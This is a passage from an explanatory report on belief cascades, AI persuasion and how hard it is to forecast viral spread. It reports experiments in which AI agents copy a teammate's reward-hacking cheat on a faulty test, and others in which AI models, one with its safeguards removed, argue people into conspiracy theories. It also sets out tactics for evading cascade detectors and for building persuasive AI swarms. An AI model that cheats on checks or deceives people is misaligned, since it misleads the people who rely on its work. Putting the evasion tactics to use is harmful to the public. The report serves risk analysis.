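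Participants also varied widely around these averages. About 46% clearly favoured their own impression, while about 20% seemed to give the AI at least as much weight as themselves and would have followed it at once. The remaining third fitted neither description well.

A minority of 20% could matter in a network because its members would all adopt the belief at the same time. With Watts's threshold of 18%, someone with ten contacts adopts a belief once two of them have. If each contact has a 20% chance of following the AI immediately, at least two of the ten will do so 62% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because it applies a figure from one setting to another. But even a network where almost no single false post would start a large cascade might have one when the same wrong answer reaches everybody.

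The human data come from a single experiment, which used one set of news stories and was run before most people had used a chatbot. Trust in AI may be higher now, especially on subjects that people know little about. About a third of the groups settled on the opposite of the AI's verdict, whether or not the AI was right. Lu and colleagues think people may have shared a first impression of certain stories. If so, their errors weren't independent even before the AI added its own.

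### Cascades among AI agents

AI agents can also influence one another. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations using four language models and 55 policy statements. Each simulation placed 18 to 42 agents in a network with the structure of a real group of Twitter users. Either one agent argued for a statement, or one argued for it and another argued against it. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured the other agents' agreement with the statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

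With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position, compared with only 22% to 52% in the densest network. When a rival argued the other side, average opinion ended much closer to the underlying language model's initial position.

Most of the influence the researchers could trace was direct, although the paper's title suggests that cascades caused most of it. When two persuaders competed, posts that came straight from the one in favour were associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards its side over ten rounds, and posts straight from the one against with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32 towards its own. Posts passed on by other agents were associated with a shift of at most about 0.05. This looks more like broadcasting than agents persuading one another in a chain. When there was only one persuader, neither kind of exposure reliably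 predicted which agents would change their views. The researchers didn't check their results against data on people.

Agents copied each other much more readily in the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and a rule against cheating. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

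A single example had most of the effect. In one experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised one model's rate from 44% to 96%, and seeing three raised it to 100%. This is closer to simple contagion than to the spread of a belief that needs several sources.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One agent was planted to cheat in every round, and 64 others were planted to always behave honestly. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

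The planted cheat can't have caused all of the cheating. At most six of the 191 agents who were free to choose (about 3%) could have seen it at first, so most of the 11% who initially cheated must have had another reason. Some may have been reacting to honest neighbours whose solutions failed the test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

How closely this resembles human behaviour depends on why the agents copied. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gave them permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The cheat also gave them working code for a problem with no honest solution, a practical benefit that a rumour doesn't offer. Both explanations have some support. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still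 used the method without it.

The rates also vary too much between models to be a guide to human behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy the accepted cheat in any of 84 cases and reported the faulty test each time. In the large networks, the copying ended with the task, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

These experiments are most relevant to people who rely on agents for information. A government department might ask twenty agents to investigate whether an AI product is safe and let them read one another's drafts. If one makes a mistake and the others copy it, the official in charge will receive twenty reports that agree, and she may assume that the agents reached their conclusions independently.

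## Whether the size of a cascade can be predicted

Predicting which claims will sweep through a society could help people prepare for the dangerous ones, but it could also help an operator choose the claim most likely to succeed. Forecasters make two kinds of prediction. An ex ante prediction uses only information available before a post begins to spread, such as its wording and its author's following. An early-observation prediction is made after watching the first minutes or shares. Early observation improves predictions a great deal, though it helps least with the largest cascades.

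### How rare large cascades are

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. Each began when somebody posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition that nobody they followed had posted before. The average cascade contained 1.3 people, including the person who started it. About one in 4,000 reached 100 people, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. The researchers needed a sample this large because "viral hits" occurred roughly once in a million cascades.

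An average cascade size of 1.3 people implies a reproduction number, R, of about 0.23. If only chance varied how many people each adopter won over, a cascade of 100 people would practically never happen, but there were about 220,000 of them. The number each adopter wins over also varies because some content is much more appealing than the rest and some accounts have millions of followers.

A link with 10,000 shares may have come from one celebrity whose followers all shared it directly, or it may have passed through a long chain of ordinary users. To tell these apart, Goel and colleagues calculated the average number of steps between two people in a cascade. If everyone shared the link directly from the celebrity, the average is about 2, because any two followers are connected through the celebrity. It was below 3 in the typical picture or video cascade, even among those with more than 10,000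 shares. For petitions, the typical average was between 7 and 8. They spread more from person to person, perhaps because few accounts with huge followings promote them.

A cascade's size was only weakly related to how much it had spread from person to person, with a correlation of 0.2 for news and close to zero for everything else. Goel and colleagues conclude that size depends mostly on the cascade's largest single broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that broadcasts also dominate the very large cascades on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Predicting a huge cascade therefore partly means predicting whether somebody famous will share the claim, which may be hard to tell from its wording.

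### The same songs in separate worlds

After a rumour has spread through a country, people can usually explain why it was bound to, but they can't check the explanation because they have seen events unfold only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab experiment, which avoided this problem by repeating the same process several times.

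They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could listen to the 48 unfamiliar songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. They randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, they could end up with different hits only through chance, which social influence could then amplify.

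The visitors who saw no download counts provided a measure of each song's appeal. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than it did between random halves of the group without counts. When a second version of the experiment showed visitors the songs in order of popularity, the gap between hits and failures widened and the hits became harder to predict.

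The most appealing songs had the least predictable market share. They were also the most likely to become the biggest hits, which suggests that extreme outcomes are especially hard to forecast. But visitors within each world seemed to agree about which songs were good, so someone who saw only that world might have thought the winner's success was inevitable.

The spread of a political claim may be easier to predict than the success of a song in the experiment, because people have political loyalties, while participants had no prior loyalty to any of the songs. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it, and this could make success harder to predict.

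### Forecasts made before a post spreads

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, asked whether forecasts fail because forecasters lack data or because the outcome is partly random. They divide success into skill and luck. Skill covers every stable attribute of a post and its author, including appeal, quality and following, and luck is the randomness that remains. The best possible forecast for a post is the average size of all cascades with the same skill, so the error that nobody can remove is:

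share due to luck = (average variance among posts of equal skill) / (variance among all posts)

R² is the fraction of the variation in cascade size that a forecast explains. It is 0 for a forecaster who always guesses the average and 1 for one who is always exactly right. The highest possible R² is 1 minus the share of the variation that remains among equally good posts by equally popular authors. If such posts vary almost as much as posts in general, no amount of data will produce an R² far above 0.

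Martin and colleagues tested whether cascade size can be predicted, using 852 million tweets containing links, all from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and predicted cascade sizes in the last week. The content of the link explained almost none of the variation in size, with R² well below 0.05 even when the model included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user who posted it, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's last 200 tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data.

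The author's past record alone predicted the size of a cascade almost as well as all the information together. A newly created fake account has no such record, so these forecasts would work worst on the accounts that an AI swarm might use. Even an R² of 0.48 reduces the typical error by only about 28% compared with guessing the average every time.

Better data might improve on this, so Martin and colleagues also looked for a theoretical ceiling on accuracy. They simulated 8 billion cascades on a network of 7 million users, in which the forecaster knew who started each cascade and exactly how contagious it was (its R). When every post had the same R, at a level realistic for Twitter, the best possible R² was 0.93. When R averaged 0.2 but varied by 15% between posts, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the R of every post. The ceiling was also sensitive to small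 errors in estimating R. With R at 0.3, increasing the error from 20% to 30% lowered the ceiling from 0.8 to below 0.6.

The ceiling falls because more contagious posts are also much more variable. In the simplest branching process, where only chance varies how many people each adopter wins over, the variance of cascade size is

R / (1 − R)³

At R = 0.2, the average cascade has 1.25 people, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. At R = 0.99, the average is 100, with a standard deviation of nearly 1,000. A forecaster who knew that R was exactly 0.99 would predict 100 people and would usually be badly wrong. Most of these cascades stay far smaller, and a few grow far larger.

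The simulation leaves out close-knit communities and limited attention, so its limit on how accurately cascade sizes can be predicted may not apply to Twitter. Forecasts for groups of posts are already far more accurate than forecasts for single posts. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model that predicted average cascade sizes almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, but explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades.

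Some newer models are also designed to predict a post's success before it spreads. Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, combined the text of Reddit posts with data on which Wikipedia articles had suddenly drawn readers over the previous week. This worked better than text alone, presumably because a post does better when people are already curious about its subject. The model only sorts posts into viral and not viral, so the result isn't comparable with an R² of 0.48. A post can count as viral by reaching the top tenth of its community, which is far more common than a one-in-a-million event.

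Considering outside events seems sensible when predicting a cascade's size. In *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, Wu, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied about 58,000 cascades on Japanese-language X, each with at least 10,000 reposts, quotes and mentions. In about 63% of them, activity rose abruptly instead of building gradually, a pattern the researchers associate with broadcasts and outside news. A forecast made before a cascade starts can only take account of news that has already broken.

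### Forecasts made after a post takes off

Forecasters do much better once a cascade is under way. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) examined 150,572 photos that Facebook users had reshared at least five times. A model used data from the first five reshares to predict whether a photo would reach ten. It was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since about half of such photos reach ten.

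The speed of resharing was the best predictor. Predictions from timing alone were 78% accurate, compared with about 56% for predictions from the content of the photo. Predictions also improved as cascades grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

Predicting whether a cascade will double is much easier than predicting its size in advance. Most posts never get five reshares, so the photos in the study had already passed the point where most cascades end. The early reshares also reflect luck, such as a popular page noticing the photo, which no model could use in advance. And the model has to predict only one doubling, while a photo with five reshares would need almost 18 to reach a million.

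Among photos that reached at least 1,000 reshares, the early reshares were a poorer guide to which would grow most than they were among photos that reached at least 100. Photos that become huge successes can look much like moderate successes at the start.

Cheng and colleagues also found a natural version of the Music Lab experiment, because different people often upload the same photo. Typically one or a few copies were reshared widely and the rest spread little. Given the early reshares of ten copies, a model correctly predicted which would be reshared most in almost half of cases, compared with 10% by guessing.

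An operator who tests many versions of a claim and promotes whichever spreads most at first doesn't need to know in advance which will succeed. The difficulty of predicting a cascade's size before it starts is therefore only weak protection against a deliberate campaign.

Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (October 2026) attempted a harder task in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*. They watched Twitter cascades for 30 minutes, then predicted how much more each would grow. Their model used the number of people who had joined so far, how they were spread over successive generations of sharing, and how evenly they had joined over time. It explained about a third of the variation in later growth (R² = 0.32). Among cascades that already had at least 15 people, R² was 0.40.

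These figures are for the logarithm of growth, which keeps a few huge cascades from dominating the result, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Martin and colleagues. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 3.3, or about 1.8 for the more active cascades. The test was small, with 352 cascades from 59 claims, and only 97 of those cascades were in the active group. Simply counting people gave an R² of 0.31 overall and 0.25 in the active group. The improvement from the other measures could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals include zero.

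Larger and more elaborate models haven't made predictions much more accurate. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines a post's text and images with details of its author and its early spread. It beat 13 other models on data from Twitter and Weibo. On the Weibo data, it used the first half hour of each post's spread to predict its growth by the end of the first day. Its typical error was a factor of about 3.2, compared with about 3.3 for the best earlier model. It needs between half an hour and three hours of observed spread, so it doesn't improve forecasts made before a post starts to spread.

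*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) tested whether three general-purpose language models could predict the eventual popularity of a Bluesky or Reddit cascade from its beginning. A specialised model trained on this kind of data consistently beat them, even when they also saw four similar examples with the answers. All three were small or dated, and a stronger model might do better. But if Martin and colleagues are right that much of the outcome is luck, a better understanding of the post would remove only part of the error.

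### Why the largest cascades are the hardest to forecast

A model can be accurate on average and still be useless for predicting the rare posts that spread widely. Suppose a system flags 90% of the posts that will reach 1,000 people and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At the rate in the Twitter data from 2011 and 2012, about ten in a million posts would reach 1,000 people. The system would flag nine of those and about 10,000 others, so fewer than one warning in 1,000 would be right. Its overall accuracy would be 99%, which is lower than the 99.999% that a system would achieve by never flagging anything.

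The largest cascades are also so rare that researchers have few examples to learn from. If one cascade in 1,000 were enormous, there would still be a 70% chance that a test of 352 cascades contained none. Researchers can get more examples by collecting only large cascades, as Wu and colleagues did, but then they can't tell what distinguished those posts from the millions that failed. Data on successful posts can also make forecasting look easier than it is. Posts in Zhu and colleagues' Weibo data had an average popularity of about 270, while the average cascade in the early Twitter data contained 1.3 people.

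Platforms also change, so patterns from Facebook in 2013 may no longer hold after years of changes to feeds and ranking. Martin and colleagues tested their model on the week after its training data, when Twitter worked in much the same way, so their test doesn't show how the model would perform after larger changes. Gradual changes may matter less, because a company can keep retraining a model on recent posts. But retraining doesn't help predict the first cascade of a new kind, such as one that spreads mainly through AI assistants.

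Operators can also respond to the forecasts. If a platform watches for fast growth in the first half hour, a campaign can start slowly, or use fake accounts to give hundreds of harmless posts a burst of early shares that hides the post it is promoting. False signals of popularity also affect people directly. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up to the Music Lab experiment, distorted popularity information weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. Gupta and colleagues warn that coordinated users could manipulate the reply patterns that their proposed warning system would use.

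A campaign might spread a claim widely without producing a large cascade. Forecasting models usually treat each original post as the start of a separate cascade. If a swarm posted one false claim in 1,000 different wordings and each version reached 2,000 people, a system that checked each version separately would detect no unusually large cascade, even though the claim could have reached up to two million people. Grouping posts by what they claim would work better, but this is harder when the wording, language and images all differ.

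### Predicting one cascade or counting many

Nobody can predict the date of an earthquake, but engineers know roughly how often strong ones strike a region and set building standards accordingly. It may likewise be possible to estimate how often large cascades occur, but not how large a particular one will become. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the limits of forecasting, explains that when many parts of a system interact, researchers can often work out general statistical laws even when they cannot predict the response to a single event.

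Most policy on belief cascades depends on how often they occur. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting its courts and regulators from a sudden wave of false belief has to know whether to expect one every year or every century, but not which claim will cause it. Forecasts of individual cascades are useful mainly to people who must react within hours, such as a platform's reviewers.

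It is easier to estimate how often cascades reach a given size than to predict how large a single cascade will grow, but only for sizes that occur fairly often. In the Twitter data, cascades of 1,000 people were about 25 times as rare as cascades of 100. If each further tenfold increase in size made them another 25 times rarer, about one cascade in 1.6 billion would reach a million people. The large Facebook cascades that Cheng and colleagues studied became only about 13 times rarer with each tenfold increase. At that rate, one in 200 million would reach a million people. With a billion cascades a year, there would be about two cascades of that size every three years at the Twitter rate and five every year at the Facebook rate.

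Both slopes come from real data, but they give estimates that differ eightfold for a cascade of only a million people. For a cascade across a whole society, the uncertainty would be even larger. Neither calculation allows for AI. This uncertainty leaves a lot of room for disagreement between those who think very large cascades are the main danger and those who think they hardly ever happen.

Counting somewhat smaller cascades could still show whether AI is making a difference. The 58,000 cascades on Japanese-language X occurred over two years, or about 2,400 a month. Chance alone would usually move the monthly count by only about 50, or somewhat more because one news event can set off several cascades. A 10% increase would be noticeable within months. For an event that normally happens once a decade, even a doubling of the rate would take about 50 years to establish with any confidence.

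If AI were raising R, the number of cascades with more than 100,000 shares should also grow faster than the number with more than 10,000, whereas a simple increase in posts would raise both by about the same proportion.

A count of this kind has to separate the cascades that threaten human oversight of AI from the rest. The collection from X includes album releases and natural disasters along with politics, and a new song doesn't threaten oversight even if it is reposted a million times. The count would also miss beliefs that people take from a chatbot and never share. Finding those requires measuring people's opinions directly, before and after they use AI.

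## How far AI moves beliefs and how long the change lasts

A ten-minute conversation with an AI system can move a person's opinion on a political question by about ten points on a 100-point scale. More than half of that change fades within a month, and most of the rest within ten months. For AI to shift the beliefs of a whole society for long, people would therefore have to pass the belief on, or something around them would have to keep reinforcing it.

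### What a conversation does

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An effect of one percentage point means that participants' ratings moved one point more, on average, than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

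Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, or roughly ten points compared with seven. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in belief, while giving the AI personal details about the participant added less than half a point. Pushing the models to use more facts also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

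Small models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator with modest resources could therefore run a persuasive model outside any AI company's safeguards.

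*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI and human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

Speed and length explain most of that lead. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a later round, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' usual length and pace, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then tied with debaters who had come back after practising against it (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in the short comments of an AI swarm than in a chatbot's long answers.

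In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions a second time. For most, about ten months had passed.

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, though the interval runs from about 3% to 26%. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the original experiments. But the remaining effect makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because a polite answer would hardly influence a survey so long afterward.

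Together, the two follow-ups suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect remains after one month and 14% after ten, it shrinks by 60% in the first month and then loses about 11% of what remains each month. This curve is rough because it combines results from different models and different issues.

### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Most of these conversations were about ordinary policies that people can reasonably argue for or against. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that were nearly all false. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails. An AI then argued for or against the theory.

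In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was almost as persuasive in both directions. Arguing for the truth had an advantage only in the largest changes. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

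The AI then had a second conversation with everyone it had misled, in which it admitted the deception and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its original level. This suggests that AI-induced beliefs are not especially hard to correct, at least within minutes. But real corrections seldom come this quickly, from the source of the error, and to everyone who heard it.

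Nobody knows how long a false belief instilled by AI would last without correction, because it would be unethical to leave people misled for months to find out. Corrections of false beliefs do seem to last. In 2024, Costello and two co-authors reported that conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by about a fifth, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. The changes in policy opinions lasted much less well over one month, perhaps because a person who has learned why a theory is wrong has less reason to return to it.

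When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its attempts to promote a theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12, while its attempts to debunk one worked about as well as before. It could still mislead people by arranging true facts suggestively. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

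The most important result for belief cascades is what people were willing to tell others. Participants in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After the AI argued for a theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it rose by only about 9 points with Claude and a similar amount with Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance.

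A cascade needs people who pass the belief on. If nine in every 100 people who talk to the AI then post about the theory, each post would have to bring in about 11 new people, all as strongly affected, for R to reach 1. Each post against the theory would have to bring in only four or five. So even where AI spreads truth and falsehood equally well in private, the correction is more likely to spread from person to person.

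This seems to conflict with Pennycook and colleagues' finding that a headline's truth hardly affects whether people intend to share it. But writing a post in one's own words takes more thought than sharing someone else's headline, and it puts the writer's reputation at risk. These participants were also unsure of the theory at the start, and committed believers might have been less cautious.

People's reluctance to share their beliefs with each other doesn't protect them from a chatbot that speaks to each of them directly. Their friends also can't argue against a new belief if they never hear about it.

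### Opinions and actions

Changing what people think is a different task from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

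The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. The experiments compared too few versions to rule out a moderate correlation, but other results point the same way. Supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced more signatures, and mixing all the strategies produced the most.

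The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures it produced came mainly from existing supporters. A campaign could therefore generate many petitions or letters without changing many minds. Officials who received them, and other voters, might conclude that public opinion had shifted. In this way, mobilising existing supporters could start a belief cascade that persuasion alone would not.

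Studies that measure only opinions may miss part of AI's political influence. They may also exaggerate it, since a ten-point shift in opinion doesn't necessarily change how anyone votes. Signing a petition takes little effort, and it is unclear whether AI could as easily persuade people to do something that requires money or courage.

### From one person to a population

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people the AI reaches. As an illustration, suppose that AI conversations reach 20% of a country's adults and move each of them by ten points, and that 40% of the effect remains after a month. The average shift across the country is then:

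0.20 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.8 points

If only 14% remains after ten months, the shift is down to about 0.3 points.

These averages are small, but they could matter in a close vote. If opinions are spread around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 0.8 points would turn an even split into about 51.3% to 48.7%.

People may also pass the belief on. If each person affected brings in R others on average, the total number of people reached is multiplied by 1/(1 − R), as in the branching process. The table below is based on the generous assumption that hearing the claim from a friend has the same effect as talking to the AI. It also doesn't adjust for people who hear the claim twice.

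| Onward spread | Share of the country reached | Average shift after one month | Average shift after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| R = 0.23, as on Twitter in 2011–12 | 26% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| R = 0.5 | 40% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| The claim reaches everyone | 100% | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |

As the last row shows, even a claim that reached every adult in the country would move average opinion by only four points after a month, if each person heard it once and reacted like the participants in these experiments. This weakens the case that rare, very large cascades are the main danger. A cascade would transform a society's beliefs only if people reacted far more strongly to hearing a claim from many others than to hearing it from one AI.

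Talking to the same people repeatedly could matter more than reaching more people. Suppose the same 20% of adults have one such conversation every month, each conversation adds ten points, and each effect fades along the curve described earlier. After ten months, these people would have moved by about 25 points. The national average would have moved by five, which is more than a single conversation with every adult would achieve.

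This calculation almost certainly overestimates the effect, because people would hear the same arguments again and those still unconvinced would be the hardest to move. But nobody has tested how quickly the effect shrinks with repeated exposure. If it shrinks slowly, everyday use of chatbots that share a slant is a greater risk than any single viral claim, which would support the view that humans lose control gradually.

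### Why copied beliefs can break easily

A belief that people copy from one another may last longer than one from a single conversation, because they keep seeing others hold it. However, the 1992 theory of information cascades gives a reason to doubt this, because people who join a cascade later add no evidence. If each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, people in a cascade are only about 75% sure that it is correct, however many have joined.

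Now suppose a newspaper publishes a test result that goes against adopting. If such tests are right just 57% of the time, the next person with an unfavourable signal will stop copying and follow her own evidence. If they are right 88% of the time, even people with favourable signals will reject, and the cascade reverses at once.

Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades are fragile because people start copying as soon as the evidence from earlier choices slightly outweighs their own. A society in a cascade is therefore always close to switching. People might switch merely because they suspect that circumstances have changed, so behaviour can change much more often than circumstances do.

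A correct belief that people hold only because others do is as easy to dislodge as a false one. If most people trust a safety regulator because everybody else seems to, a single false report that they consider fairly reliable could make them doubt the regulator.

The theory also assumes that people know how little evidence a crowd's agreement contains. Someone who mistook ten copied choices for ten independent judgments would follow her own unfavourable signal only after contrary news from a source that was right about 99.95% of the time. The same cascade can therefore be very fragile or almost unbreakable, depending on whether people realise that the others copied. An AI swarm works by hiding this copying, so exposing its accounts could weaken the cascade more than rebutting its claims would.

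### False leads that correct themselves

Experiments suggest that people make nearly the opposite mistake and give too little weight to what others have done. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that this usually stops a crowd from staying wrong. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A without seeing anyone else's choice, but 95% of the first people happen to choose it. If the next people compromise between their own preference and the crowd's, about 55% of them will choose A. That is still a majority, but a smaller one, so the people after them feel less pressure to choose A. A can keep its lead only if each new group chooses it at least as often as the people before did.

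How long the correction takes depends on how strongly people follow the crowd. If they give the crowd's choices a weight of w and their own preferences the rest, the gap between A's share so far and the share it would have without influence shrinks as follows:

gap after n choices = starting gap × (n₀ / n)^(1 − w)

Here n₀ is the number of choices at the start. If n₀ = 100 and w = 0.5, A loses its majority after about 520 total choices. If w = 0.9, that takes about 390,000. So even a crowd that is certain to correct itself eventually can take impractically long to do so.

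*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) was the hardest test of self-correction. Music Lab researchers Salganik and Watts let visitors download songs for a while, then secretly inverted the popularity rankings. The most popular of the 48 songs swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Most songs then did better or worse in line with their false ranking, but the very best recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the list now led them to worse ones.

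Van de Rijt looked again at the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse song. In every pair, the better song gained ground over the rest of the experiment. Among later visitors, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one of the two groups and by 75 to 74 in the other. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) help explain why the better songs recovered. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, they used data from the first Music Lab experiments to separate the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A false ranking could therefore bring a bad song more listeners without making those listeners more likely to download it.

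Political claims are different because people often can't check them for themselves. Few people could ever find out whether a laboratory concealed a test result, for example, whereas anyone can judge a song by listening to it for three minutes. When people have no experience of their own to compare with the crowd's view, they have less reason to abandon it.

To see whether a false lead would disappear completely, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They made seven choices, including one between film stars running for president and one between environmental measures. He gave the less popular option in each pair a false lead of about 93%. The first hundred people chose it roughly half the time, later groups chose it less, and in all seven cases the other option ended up with a majority.

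In these experiments, the crowd returns to the choice most people would make alone, which isn't always correct. If most people would believe a false rumour without any influence from others, self-correction would lead the crowd back to the rumour. Similarly, if everyone privately asks the same chatbot before looking at what others think, the crowd will tend to return to the chatbot's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

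False approval may also be harder to undo than false disapproval. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who took more than 100,000 comments on a website and gave a random selection of them a false first vote, for or against. A false vote in favour made later readers more likely to vote in favour. A false vote against made later readers more likely to vote against, but it also prompted others to vote in favour, and their votes cancelled the effect. An operator might therefore find it easier to make a bad idea look popular than to make a good one look unpopular.

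The effect of popularity can be quite weak, however. In an earlier study that van de Rijt reanalysed, people signed a petition 67% of the time when they saw that it had over a million signatures, and 62% of the time when it had fewer than 100. In the petition experiments with AI, one conversation added 13 to 20 percentage points. The settings are too different for an exact comparison, but a false signature count seems to be much less persuasive than an argument.

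### When a shift outlives its cause

A shift in belief outlasts the campaign that started it when something else sustains it. For example, people may stop seeing the alternative. In another version of his experiment, van de Rijt showed each person only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer automatically recorded it as the new person's choice.

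Under this rule, an option's lead grows whenever more than half of the people who see both options choose it. That happened in two of the seven cases, the presidential candidates and the environmental measures, even though most people who couldn't see others' choices preferred the other option. The option that fewer people preferred on their own then became locked in, because fewer and fewer people saw the other one. For the candidates, the majority was small enough to be due to chance. But the result is a reason to worry about feeds and chatbots that mainly show people what is already popular, because a crowd can't correct its choice if people never see the alternative.

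A shift can also last because people lose out when they differ from the rest of their group. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on committed minorities that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. They put people into online groups of 20 to 30, where pairs earned money if both people independently gave the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants began to insist on a different one. Minorities smaller than about a quarter of the group failed, while those of about a quarter or more reliably won the others over.

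An operator needs eight fake accounts to make up a quarter of a group with 24 real members, but almost 17 million to do the same on a platform with 50 million real users. An AI swarm is therefore much more likely to reach this threshold in a small community than in a whole country, though it could try one community after another.

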